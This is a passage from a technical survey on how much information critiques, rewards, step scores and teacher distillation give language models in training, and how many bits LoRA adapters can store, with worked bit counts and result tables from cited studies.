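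Formatting can inflate the measured gain. The model may already give 0.28 a probability of 64% and the equivalent 7/25 only 2%. A critic who writes "give your answer as a fraction" could swap these probabilities, a gain of 5 bits for 7/25, though the critique contains no mathematics. To avoid this, researchers would have to add up the probabilities of all the correct ways to write the answer.

Models also tend to repeat text that appears in their prompt. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies small tool-using models that repeat a call they have just seen fail. It measures how the call's log-probability changes after the failure. To separate the effect of seeing the call again from the effect of learning that it failed, it also shows the model the same call with an uninformative result. Suppose the call has a probability of 10% at first, 40% after the uninformative result and 20% after the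 error message. Copying has added 2 bits and the error message has removed 1. Comparing only the first and last figures would wrongly suggest that the error message made the call more likely. Similarly, a critique that contains the correct answer may raise that answer's probability partly through copying, even if the critic mentions it only to reject it.

Another common score measures how closely feedback relates to the model's response, not to the right answer. Some training methods show a model feedback on its own response, then credit each token of the response by how much the feedback raises its log-probability. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, prove that these credits add up to the *pointwise mutual information* between the response and the feedback, which is mutual information for one particular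 pair, before averaging over pairs. The proof assumes that the model's predictions with and without feedback come from a single consistent probability distribution, which training does not guarantee. Even if that assumption holds, a critic who merely summarised the response could score highly.

Shen and colleagues also found that the score gives credit to generic wording. On one programming problem, "import" and "To solve this problem efficiently" received about as much credit as the choice of algorithm. To correct this, they recalculate the probabilities with a different problem in the prompt and subtract part of the result. This removed most of the credit for generic wording, while words specific to the problem, such as "swap" and "contiguous", kept their credit. *Learning to Accumulate Knowledge with Mutual Information* (2026) uses a similar comparison to encourage a model to write notes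 specific to the experience they describe.

Ranking tokens by log-probability gain can also be misleading. Moeini, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation*, point out that an increase from 0.01 to 0.02 ranks above one from 0.40 to 0.60, since the gains are 1 bit and 0.58 bits. In one of their synthetic tests, feedback raised the correct token from 95% to 98% and a wrong one from 1% to 1.2%. The wrong token gained more in proportion, so training on such examples could make a model prefer it. The paper's measure instead divides each increase by one minus the token's starting probability, which gives 0.01 for the increase from 0.01 to 0.02 and 0.33 for the one from 0.40 to 0.60. Logarithms are still suitable for counting bits, because an average over tokens weights each gain by the token's probability, so a large relative gain on a very unlikely token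 contributes little.

Estimators that work without a known answer have their own problems. Some test how well a model can match each critique to its own transcript among N candidates. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) notes that a common estimator of this kind levels off at log N, so with 64 candidates its estimate can't exceed 6 bits. *PromptNCE* (2026) describes asking a language model for the probabilities directly, and compares five ways of doing so with values derived from human data. Any of these estimates also becomes less reliable once someone trains a critic to maximise it. *Scoring Rules!* (2026) shows that text metrics based on mutual information resist manipulation only to within their estimation error.

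Researchers can avoid probabilities and measure how often the model succeeds after reading the critique. *DENSE* (2026) defines the *utility* of feedback as the change in pass probability from the first attempt to the next, which measures performance rather than bits. In the example with 7/25, a rise from 2% to 32% would be a utility of 30 percentage points. Utility also includes any improvement from simply trying again, so researchers need to compare the result with attempts that received no critique.

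### Critiques that contain nothing new

Suppose the policy writes a critique of its own attempt after seeing only the transcript and the reward. The critique depends on the target only through those two things, so

$$I(R,F;S\mid\tau)=I(R;S\mid\tau)\le h(p)$$

Like the proof of the one-bit limit, this calculation takes the policy's weights as given. A critique of any length then adds no information beyond what the reward contains. If the policy hasn't seen the reward, the critique delivers zero bits.

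As with trained step scorers, a different model can still add information if its weights contain facts that the policy's weights lack. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly points out that when an error comes from a gap in a model's knowledge, the model's own feedback cannot supply the missing fact.

In a worked example in *DIANOIA* (2026), a model's unreliable verdict on an answer removes 0.446 of the 0.971 bits of uncertainty about whether the answer is correct. This is consistent with the zero because the calculation does not take the transcript as given. The verdict is informative to someone who has not read the attempt, but it contains nothing new for the policy that wrote both the attempt and the verdict.

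Reviewing one's own work can still help. Suppose a derivation has two places where a minus sign may be missing, each with an independent 50% chance. The final sign is right if neither is missing or both are. A learner can see both places but can only add up separate evidence from each, as a linear classifier does. Neither place alone indicates whether the final sign is right, so the learner still has one bit of uncertainty. If a critic then writes "exactly one minus sign is missing", the learner knows that the final sign is wrong. The critic only worked out a consequence of what was already on the page, so the sentence delivers no bits in Shannon's sense, but it removes this learner's one bit of uncertainty.

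The theory of *usable information*, which includes the V-information that Mao and colleagues recommend, measures this kind of help. Xu and colleagues start with a *predictive family* V, the set of prediction rules that the learner is able to use. They define its uncertainty about Y after seeing X as the smallest average surprisal that any rule in the family can achieve:

$$H_V(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in V}\;\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right]$$

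The usable information from X to Y is the drop in this uncertainty when the learner sees X:

$$I_V(X\to Y)=H_V(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_V(Y\mid X)$$

If V contains every possible rule, this equals mutual information. A critique's value is the information it adds to the transcript and reward, H_V(S | τ, R) − H_V(S | τ, R, F). *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a general conditional measure of this kind. In the example with the minus signs, the added information is one bit for a linear learner and zero for a learner that can combine the two clues.

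Encryption is a more extreme example. An encrypted message may have the same mutual information with an enemy's plans as the decrypted text, because unlimited computation could recover one from the other. A reader who cannot break the code can use almost none of that information. Xu and colleagues therefore describe decryption as creating usable information and say that their measure violates the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation, since the transformation only makes existing information easier to use. The two descriptions are compatible because the inequality applies to mutual information, which decryption does not increase.

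The log-probability gain from the previous method measures how one particular model's predictions change, so it is closer to usable information than to mutual information. It differs from usable information, whose definition lets the learner use the best rule in its family each time, including one that ignores the critique. Average usable information therefore cannot be negative, though *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that its value for a single example can be. A fixed model's average gain can be negative if the model follows bad critiques.

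The value of a critique also depends on the learner. A learner gains nothing from the remark about minus signs if it can already combine the two clues, or if it cannot understand the remark. This may help explain the results in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains a model on the predictions it makes after seeing feedback. The paper reports larger gains for larger models and sometimes worse results than GRPO for weak ones.

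*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) separates the useful part of such computation from the noise. It defines *epiplexity* as the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data. A rough estimate is the area under a model's loss curve above its final loss. One of the paper's examples is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself. The game rules and training algorithm take few bits to describe, but the trained weights contain a great deal of structure. Self-written critiques could add structure in a similar way. However, epiplexity does not measure whether the structure is relevant to a task, so a critic's elaborate but consistent writing style would also count.

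### Self-written critiques and informed ones

Researchers sometimes call a critique self-written even though the model was given the answer. In *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026), a model writes a "self-critique" of its failed attempt at a multiple-choice question after being given the correct letter. With four options, the letter carries at most 2 bits, or 1.58 if the model's own choice has already been ruled out. The model computes the rest of the critique itself, including where its reasoning failed, so the rest adds no new information. In *Feedback Friction*, the model that generates its own feedback is also given the correct answer and, where available, a worked solution, which can carry far more bits than a letter.

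*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki et al., 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. It tested 13 open-weight models with 1 to 120 billion parameters, allowing up to ten attempts at each problem. After each failure, a model either tried again without a critique, wrote its own critique, or received one from another model. None of the critics saw the correct answer. The episode ended as soon as an attempt succeeded, so a model asked to try again could infer that it had failed. The table gives the average share of problems solved within ten attempts. The last column uses the best available critic for each model.

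| Task | Plain retry | Own critique | Best outside critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 43.9% | 48.6% | 60.5% |
| Codeforces (programming) | 52.8% | 57.0% | 68.7% |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 12.0% | 12.6% | 21.6% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | 18.2% | 26.9% | 33.2% |

On Omni-MATH and Linguini, the model critiqued its own work without outside information, so the 4.7-point gain on Omni-MATH must come from extra computation or chance. The effect on Linguini was close to zero, and the paper is inconsistent about its direction, with plain retry slightly ahead in the text. On the other two tasks, the critic also saw test results or a comparison with the correct grid, which models that simply retried apparently did not. This extra information may account for some of the 8.7-point gain on ARC-AGI-1.

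The outside critics beat plain retry by about 10 to 17 points. Choosing the best critic after seeing the results exaggerates this gain, but with 300 to 512 problems per task, chance probably accounts for no more than three or four points of it. On Omni-MATH and Linguini, the critics had seen only what the learner had, so any bits they delivered must have come from their own weights.

In a further test with four Gemma 4 models, Cupiał and colleagues showed the critic the correct answer. The share of problems solved within ten attempts rose from 19.5% to 46.3% on Linguini, but only from 36.2% to 40.8% on ARC-AGI-1. They suggest that the answer helps most when the critic could not have worked it out. This fits the theory, since an answer the critic could already produce delivers no bits. On Omni-MATH, average accuracy over the ten turns rose from 42.8% to 47.5% when the critic was shown the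 final answer. Showing it the full solution, which is much longer, gave no further benefit, with accuracy at 47.1%.

Some critics may have given the answer away, although they were instructed not to. An audit found leaks in no more than 5% of critiques on Omni-MATH and Linguini, but a model that fails repeatedly receives up to nine critiques in an episode. If 5% of critiques leaked independently, 37% of episodes with nine critiques would contain at least one leak. Leaks could therefore explain part of the large gain on Linguini.

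The learner seemed to matter more than the critic. When all 13 models served in both roles, differences between learners explained 77% to 97% of the variation in improvement, and differences between critics explained 1% to 12%. Cupiał and colleagues conclude that the ability to act on feedback is a central bottleneck, but their figures do not isolate this ability because they include the improvement each learner would have made by retrying without a critique. On Omni-MATH, retrying alone raised accuracy by 20.7 points, more than half of the 36.9-point improvement with the best critic.

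## Do models learn more per episode when feedback is richer?

The bit counts so far describe how much an ideal learner could learn from each message. Only experiments can show whether a language model trained by gradient steps improves faster when the message contains more information.

A fair comparison starts both runs from the same model and gives them the same prompts, the same number of episodes and roughly the same number of generated tokens. Token counts can differ even when episode counts match, because a method that lets the model revise its answer after a critique generates two responses where ordinary training generates one. The comparison should also hold fixed the cost of the feedback and the knowledge available to its source, but few studies control for all of these factors. If, for example, an answer key grades one run and a model thirty times the learner's size comments on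 the other, the second run may do better because comments are more informative than grades, or only because the larger model is better at the task.

### Step scores on problems the model almost never solves

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses a simplified language model that writes N tokens from a vocabulary of k, with exactly one correct response to each prompt. The outcome reward is 1 if the whole response is correct. The process reward is given after every token and is 1 if all tokens so far are correct.

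With outcome rewards, the number of episodes needed for a prompt grows in proportion to 1/α, where α is the starting model's probability of writing the correct response. If α is reasonably large, a policy gradient does about as well as any method could. If the starting model is no better than random guessing on some prompts, α for those prompts is k^(−N), where N is the number of tokens in the response and k is the number of possible tokens at each position. The number of reward checks can then grow like k^N. With process rewards, the number of checks grows like N × k, because the model can find the correct first token before it looks for the second.

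They also ran a small synthetic test with 128 tokens per response and a vocabulary of 32. After pre-training a base model on correct responses, they trained it for 4,000 steps of 1,024 episodes each, once with outcome rewards and once with process rewards. The prompts fell into 32 clusters. At the centres of four clusters, the base model gave the correct response a probability below one in a trillion. Outcome rewards improved none of the four, while process rewards raised their average probability. Overall test error levelled off with outcome rewards but kept falling with process rewards.

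The bit counts predict this. If each token in a 128-token response is right about 81% of the time, the whole response has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being correct. The outcome reward then carries 0.00000000004 bits per episode, while the step scores, which locate the first error, carry about 3.7 bits. Each cluster received about 128,000 episodes, so at the starting pass rate the chance of even one success at such a centre was below one in seven million.

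The two runs used the same starting model, prompts and number of episodes, but different graders. The process grader made up to 128 checks per response instead of one, and it had to recognise the correct next token at every point. A grader that can do this could instead supply the correct answers for supervised fine-tuning. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume that accurate process rewards are available, and leave open how to learn them.

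### When outcome rewards are enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that learning from outcomes needs no more data than learning from step scores, apart from a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. In their main setting, the learner has a fixed set of past episodes. Every step has a true reward, but the data records only the total for each episode. The learner looks for step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals, then trains on them as if they were real. For any policy π, the error in its estimated average reward is at most of the order of

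$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of episodes, |𝓡| is the number of reward functions under consideration, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. C, which measures how well the data covers what π does, is the largest factor by which π is more likely than the data-collecting policy to reach a given situation and take a given action there.

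The bound's usefulness depends on the size of C. In a maze, many routes lead to the same junction, so C can be small even if π follows a route that never appears in the data. A language model's situation is usually the entire text so far, and two different texts never merge into one. C is then at least π's probability of writing the whole response divided by the starting model's. If the starting model writes the correct response once in a trillion attempts and π always writes it, C is at least a trillion, and the bound is useless without more than a trillion episodes. The theorem therefore isn't useful for the four clusters on which outcome training stalled.

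Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu give another reason why both results can hold. Jia and colleagues count the labelled episodes needed to learn a reward function, but a policy must then find a response that earns the reward. In the worst case this search takes exponentially many queries, even if the learned reward function is perfect. A gap between step rewards and outcome rewards can also appear in theory when an agent has to collect its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Jia and colleagues with Fan Chen, identifies a problem that is easy with a reward at every step but not with a single reward at the end.

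Jia and colleagues also study step scores that trainers compute from outcomes, as Math-Shepherd does. They prove that a step's advantage, which is how much the step changes the expected final reward, is a sound step score, but that using the expected final reward itself can lead to a worse policy. This favours scoring a step by the change between successive Math-Shepherd scores rather than by the scores themselves.

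Some of the evidence for step scores comes from training verifiers, which judge solutions, and not from training policies. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) calculates that step scores reduce the number of examples a verifier needs by a factor of about n/ln n when solutions have n steps. For 20 steps, the predicted and measured factors were both 6.7, well below the twentyfold increase in the number of labels.

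*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared verifiers trained on step labels with verifiers trained on outcome labels, using each to pick the best of 500 candidate solutions to each problem. The verifiers trained on step labels picked better, whether the training data had one solution per problem or 200. In one of these comparisons, the same large model supplied both kinds of label, so the difference can't be due to the supervisor's knowledge. But picking the best of 500 solutions is a different task from training a policy to write them.

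### A teacher that scores every token

In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reported a much larger effect from much denser feedback. The model being trained, called the student, writes a response. A second model, the teacher, doesn't write anything, but calculates the probability it would have given to each of the student's tokens. Token y_t then receives the advantage

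$$A_t=\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{p_{\text{student}}(y_t)}$$

Each model calculates its probability from the prompt x and the text before the token, written y_<t. A token that the teacher finds less likely than the student does gets a negative advantage. In one example, a student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalised the tokens that began the misguided lines of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable by then.

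To measure the speed-up, Thinking Machines Lab first trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on mathematics with ordinary reinforcement learning. It then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy learned from the teacher's token scores and matched its performance in fewer than 10 gradient steps, compared with 70 for the original run. Distillation also worked with shorter responses and smaller batches, so it used 50 to 100 times less compute overall.

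That figure compares the cost of the distillation alone with the cost of the run that produced the teacher. For anyone who had to create the teacher first, the two runs together would cost 1% to 2% more than reinforcement learning alone.

By the data-processing inequality, the teacher's scores cannot carry more information about the answer key than the teacher got from its own rewards, which was at most one bit per episode. The student received that information in far fewer steps than the teacher did. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can absorb more per episode than pass-or-fail rewards provide, but not that token scores are a more efficient way to discover a new strategy. Thinking Machines Lab similarly describes reinforcement learning as a search that uses most of its compute to find a strategy, which is easy to teach once found.

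A second experiment trained the student on a single prompt, a calculus problem, for 20 steps of 256 responses each. The student came close to the teacher's score on AIME 2024. After the first success on a problem, pass-or-fail rewards give no more information about the answer, but the teacher's scores kept giving information about how the teacher reasons.

Other figures for this method involve teachers that did not start as copies of the student, so part of the gain comes from the teacher's skill. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the developers of Qwen3, whose small model scored 74.4% on AIME 2024 after 1,800 GPU hours of distillation and 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. For its own method, Thinking Machines Lab reports a saving of 9 to 30 times relative to supervised fine-tuning on two million examples, a result it extrapolated from a smaller run. *Rethinking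 On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that a teacher with higher scores is not enough. The teacher must offer capabilities that the student has not already met in training and reason in a way that is compatible with the student's.

### Marks from a judge

A direct test of rubrics would train one policy on a judge's separate marks and another on the same judge's overall score. Yazdani and colleagues found that training with a full rubric produced only a slightly better policy than training with half of it. Their experiment doesn't quite provide the direct test, because both methods reduced the marks to one reward per response.

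*TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a single score with marks on particular parts of a response. GPT-4o writes a critique of a response, then lists the phrases that the critique identifies as good or poor. An 8-billion-parameter reward model learns to produce both the critique and the list. During policy training, tokens in good phrases receive +1, tokens in poor phrases −1, and the rest 0. The policy never receives the critique, and its update uses only these marks, which carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits per token.

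Every run in the comparison starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The single-score baseline uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO. ROUGE-L, the summarization metric, measures how much of a human-written summary's wording appears in the same order in the model's summary.

| Feedback | Coding problems solved | Summaries (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|
| One score per response | 62.5% | 0.262 |
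| Step scores | 60.3% | 0.254 |
| Marks on about 70% of tokens | not reported | 0.196 |
| Marks on phrases, chosen without written reasoning | 59.2% | 0.275 |
| Marks on phrases, chosen after written reasoning | 66.1% | 0.291 |

More marks did not reliably produce better training. Step scores did slightly worse than a single score on both tasks, and marking most of the tokens did much worse. Wang and colleagues attribute the second result to noise from marks on function words and matters of style. On coding, marks chosen without written reasoning also did worse than a single score. GPT-4o chose the phrases both with and without the reasoning, so its knowledge alone cannot explain the 6.9-point gap between the last two rows. The reasoning probably made the marks more accurate, but GPT-4o's programming skill may still account for part of their 3.6-point gain over a single score.

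### Training on revised answers

A critique can also affect a model's weights through a revised answer. *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a method called Critique-GRPO.

1. The policy writes a group of responses to a question.
2. If all of them fail, it receives a critique of each response and writes a revised version.
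3. The trainer adds some of the revisions to the group, preferring correct ones, and scores everything as pass or fail.
4. The trainer removes the critique from the prompt and makes the successful revisions more likely as answers to the original question.

An additional weighting, called *policy shaping*, strengthens the update on tokens that the policy would rarely have written without the critique.

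The critique changes which responses can be rewarded, although its text never enters the gradient. A group of responses that would all have failed, and so produced no update, can now include a success. The proof of the one-bit limit also no longer applies to the revised response, because that response's text depends on information from the critic.

Zhang and colleagues trained two models on 4,000 mathematics problems and averaged their accuracy over eight benchmarks. The pass-or-fail row below reports the stronger of their two GRPO baselines.

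| Feedback | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.0% | 53.2% |
| Pass or fail | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Also a statement that the solution is wrong | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Also the correct answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| A step-by-step critique instead | 47.1% | 68.3% |

The correct answer can carry many bits, but adding it raised the average by only 0.7 and 0.3 points. A separate test used training problems that a model had failed four times out of four after ordinary GRPO. Step-by-step critiques led to a successful revision on 55% of them, compared with about 7% when the feedback said only that the solution was wrong or added just the correct answer. Information about the method seems to have mattered more than information about the answer, since knowing that the answer is 7/25 doesn't help much if the model can't work out how to reach it.

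The comparison has two weaknesses. The runs used the same problems, but Critique-GRPO generated additional responses whenever a whole group failed. Most of the average gain over pass-or-fail training also comes from two small tests, AMC 2023 (40 problems) and AIME 2024 (30 problems). Together they contribute 83% of the gain from step-by-step critiques for the first model and 66% for the second.

### The model as its own teacher

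In self-distillation, the same model is the teacher when its prompt includes the feedback and the student when it doesn't. Training aims to make the student do as well on its first attempt as the teacher does after reading the feedback.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* applies the token formula from on-policy distillation, using as the teacher the same model with the feedback F in its prompt, π_θ(y_t | x, F, y_<t). This gives the token credits that Shen and colleagues analysed. In one example, a model had to list the numbers from 1 to n and wrote code that included n. The feedback was "Don't include n." With that sentence in its prompt, the model gave lower probabilities to the few tokens that set the end of the range, while the probabilities of most other tokens stayed the same.

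The main test used 131 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with Qwen3-8B as the policy. Self-distillation reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated responses.

This comparison is fairer than most because both methods started from the same model and ran the same kind of tests on its programs. GRPO used only the reward, while self-distillation also used error messages and the inputs that caused them. Neither used a larger model, and self-distillation's extra computation was one more pass over text the policy had already written. However, the researchers trained and evaluated the model on the same problems, and used half of the final tests during training. Error messages can reveal test inputs, so some of the gain may come from information about particular tests.

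The researchers also separated the effect of the feedback's content from the effect of applying it token by token. When they averaged the token advantages into one number per response, as GRPO does, the method still beat GRPO. Keeping a separate advantage for each token improved results further.

Another test varied whether the teacher saw the error output, a successful program from the same group (if there was one), or both. The student reached 39.9% when the teacher saw only the error output, 42.6% when it saw only the successful program, and 48.3% when it saw both, so the two kinds of feedback evidently complement each other.

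In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with critiques from Qwen3-235B, a model about thirty times larger. In one method, the learner revises its answer after a critique, then trains to give the revised answer on its first attempt. In the other, it also learns to predict the critique's text, as in supervised fine-tuning. The table shows first-attempt performance without critiques. For the second column, the learner saw critiques between attempts but was trained with ordinary GRPO.

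| Task | Reward only | Critiques, ordinary GRPO | Learning from revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500 | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (out of 10) | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

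The second and third columns show the effect of the training rule, since both methods received critiques from the same model. On Knights and Knaves, ordinary GRPO with critiques did no better than training on rewards alone, because it had no direct way to use the critiques to improve the first attempt. Learning from revisions more than doubled the accuracy. Binary Matrix is the clear exception, as ordinary GRPO got most of the benefit there.

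The baseline also matters, because comparing revisions with their own average produces no update when all of them succeed. Song and colleagues therefore compare them with the average of the first attempts. If that average is 0.2, each successful revision has an advantage of 0.8.

One experiment tested whether the content of the critiques mattered by replacing each one with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct. Learning from revisions then worked less well on both MATH500 and Knights and Knaves.

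The writing tasks have no answer key, so the reward was a judge's score. Learning from revisions beat training on that score alone by 1.97 points on LitBench, but by only 0.79 on WritingBench. WritingBench includes tasks other than the stories used in training, and GPT-4.1 mini, a different model from the critic, did the grading. The trained model may therefore have learned some of the critic's preferences as well as how to write better.

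### How closely the gains follow the bits

Bit counts predict the results best when a pass-or-fail reward carries almost no information. Outcome training stalled at a success rate of one in a trillion, as the theory implies. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* reports a milder case, in which the starting model solved fewer than 3% of the programming problems within 64 tries. Training on the feedback from each failed attempt needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to find solutions.

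At ordinary pass rates, the gains from richer feedback are much smaller than the increase in the ceiling. A teacher can assign several thousand scores to a response of several thousand tokens, but distillation reduced the number of gradient steps only by a factor of 7 to 10. Most of those scores are close to zero or predictable from their neighbours. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, results were worse with feedback that had a higher ceiling, because the additional marks were less accurate.

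Some of the gain also requires no additional information. In Critique-GRPO, telling the model only that its solution was wrong repeated what the reward already showed, but still produced 44% of the full gain over pass-or-fail training for Qwen2.5-7B-Base and 41% for Qwen3-8B. The model got another try at the problems it had failed, and policy shaping helped it learn more from any success. When Zhang and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time for Qwen2.5-7B-Base, critiques raised the average score by 0.6 points, better selection of revisions by 0.7, and policy shaping by 3.1. These figures depend on the order in which the parts were added, because shaping acts on revisions that the critiques helped to produce.

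The share that comes from the critic's extra knowledge ranges from almost none to nearly all. In Thinking Machines Lab's main experiment, the student had to learn exactly what made the teacher better. In Critique-GRPO, Qwen3-8B reached 68.1% when it critiqued its own answers, almost the same as the 68.3% in the table. If it saw only its attempt and the reward, those critiques contained no new bits. Larger critics did not help Qwen2.5-7B-Base more than a small one did. It reached 48.0% with a specialised 7-billion-parameter critic, 47.1% with GPT-4o and 46.8% with Llama 3.1 405B.

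Song and colleagues found large gains on logic puzzles when a larger model wrote the critiques, but how much of the gain came from the larger model's knowledge is unknown. Replacing the critiques with "correct" or "incorrect" removed both the explanation and that knowledge. Using a copy of the learner as the critic would separate the two effects.

The self-distillation result on programming is the best evidence that richer feedback helps even when it doesn't come from a more knowledgeable critic. But the same method beat GRPO by 70.2% to 66.6% on science questions and tool use, when the only feedback was a score. In that test, self-distillation used a successful response from the group as feedback for the failed ones, so both methods had the same information. Part of the 7.6-point gain on programming probably comes from using the rewards better, and the rest from the error messages.

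## How many bits can a small adapter store?

A gain in performance does not show how much of the feedback ended up in the weights, so researchers have to measure that separately. Adapters make this easier because the base model stays frozen, so anything stored during training must be in a small, known set of parameters.

The usual kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. A language model consists largely of weight matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

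$$W=W_0+BA$$

If W₀ turns d_in inputs into d_out outputs, then A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. The adapter's *rank* is r, and the two matrices have r(d_in + d_out) parameters in total. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-1 adapter for it has 8,192 parameters and a rank-16 adapter has 131,072. B starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing until training begins. Hu and colleagues used rank-4 adapters on two matrices per layer of GPT-3, which cut the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

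### Adapters as a measuring device

If a model learns a task while only a small adapter changes, the task cannot have required more bits than the adapter holds. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) applies this reasoning to neural networks in general by searching for the smallest number of trainable dimensions that solves a task. This gives an upper limit on the solution's description length. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) adds that for a language model, this description is relative to what the model learned in pre-training. A task can therefore take few bits because the base model could already do most of it.

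The adapter size a task requires also depends on how the trainer presents the task. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3 4B on school mathematics problems and looked for the smallest adapter that reached a set accuracy on the training data. The adapter needed 2.05 million parameters when the examples included worked solutions by a larger model of the same family, but 5.2 billion, more than the model's own 4 billion, when the same problems came with only final answers.

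If a small adapter learns a task, the task needed no more bits than the adapter can store, but an adapter that fails may have had enough capacity and trained badly. The strict upper limit on capacity is the adapter's size in bits, which is 16 million for a million parameters stored at 16 bits each. Measured capacities are much lower, but better training might have stored more.

### Measuring memory with random tokens

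A model may predict ordinary text well because it has memorized the text or because it knows the language, and these are hard to tell apart. Random tokens avoid this problem because a model that has not seen the sequence cannot predict them. If each of 64 tokens is chosen at random from a set of 2,048, each token carries 11 bits and the sequence carries 704.

A model that gives a sequence x the probability p(x) can compress it to −log₂ p(x) bits. Any saving on a random sequence must come from memory, so the number of bits stored is

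$$\text{mem}(x)=704-\min\bigl(704,\,-\log_2 p(x)\bigr)$$

For example, a model that gives every correct token a probability of one half can compress the sequence to 64 bits, so it has stored 640 bits. Researchers train on larger and larger sets of sequences until the total number of stored bits stops rising, then divide it by the number of trainable parameters.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) developed this method in *How much do language models memorize?* and found that small models trained from scratch can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit parameters instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

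Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) had earlier estimated in *Physics of Language Models* that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. They trained models on invented biographies with randomly chosen facts. Each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer together carried 46.6 bits. The models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach 2 bits per parameter, and with 100 exposures they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

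Later measurements differ. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) reports 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter on random binary sequences, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 for random labels.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) question whether there is a constant. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, they tuned the training settings extensively and allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact. The width a model needed then grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, and they attribute earlier, less favourable results to short training and limited tuning. However, they leave the embedding table out of their main parameter count. This table holds a list of numbers for each token, and it grew with the number of facts. At fixed precision, the rest of the network would grow too slowly to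 store an ever larger set of random facts, so the table would have to store a growing share.

### Two to three bits per adapter parameter

Tan, Du and Feng (2026) applied the random-token method to adapters in *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?*. They pre-trained models of about 2 million and 8 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, froze them, and trained LoRA adapters on 704-bit sequences. The adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning, which can change every weight.

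Those figures come from a revised version of the paper. The first version, which gave each run 16,000 training steps, reported somewhat lower ones:

| Trainable part | Parameters | Bits stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1, smaller model | 12,288 | 21,100 | 1.71 |
| Rank 16, smaller model | 196,608 | 540,000 | 2.75 |
| Rank 1, larger model | 30,720 | 64,200 | 2.09 |
| Rank 16, larger model | 491,520 | 908,000 | 1.85 |
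| All weights, smaller model | 2.2 million | 6.81 million | at least 3.07 |

Raising the rank from 1 to 16 always increased the total number of bits stored, but bits per parameter rose in the smaller model and fell in the larger one. The fall may be due more to the training than to the adapter, since the rank-16 adapter on the larger model needed a lower learning rate to avoid diverging. Extending runs to 40,000 steps raised the measured capacity by 10% to 24%.

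Other studies find that adapters have limited capacity. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports that at a fixed rank, recall falls as the number of stored items grows, and falls sooner at low ranks. In *How LoRA Remembers?*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to memorise a phone book. The model reproduced 2% of the entries exactly with a rank-1 adapter, 56% with rank 8 and all of them with rank 64. Exact recall is a stricter test than counting bits, because one badly learned token can make an entry count as wrong even if the model has stored the rest of it.

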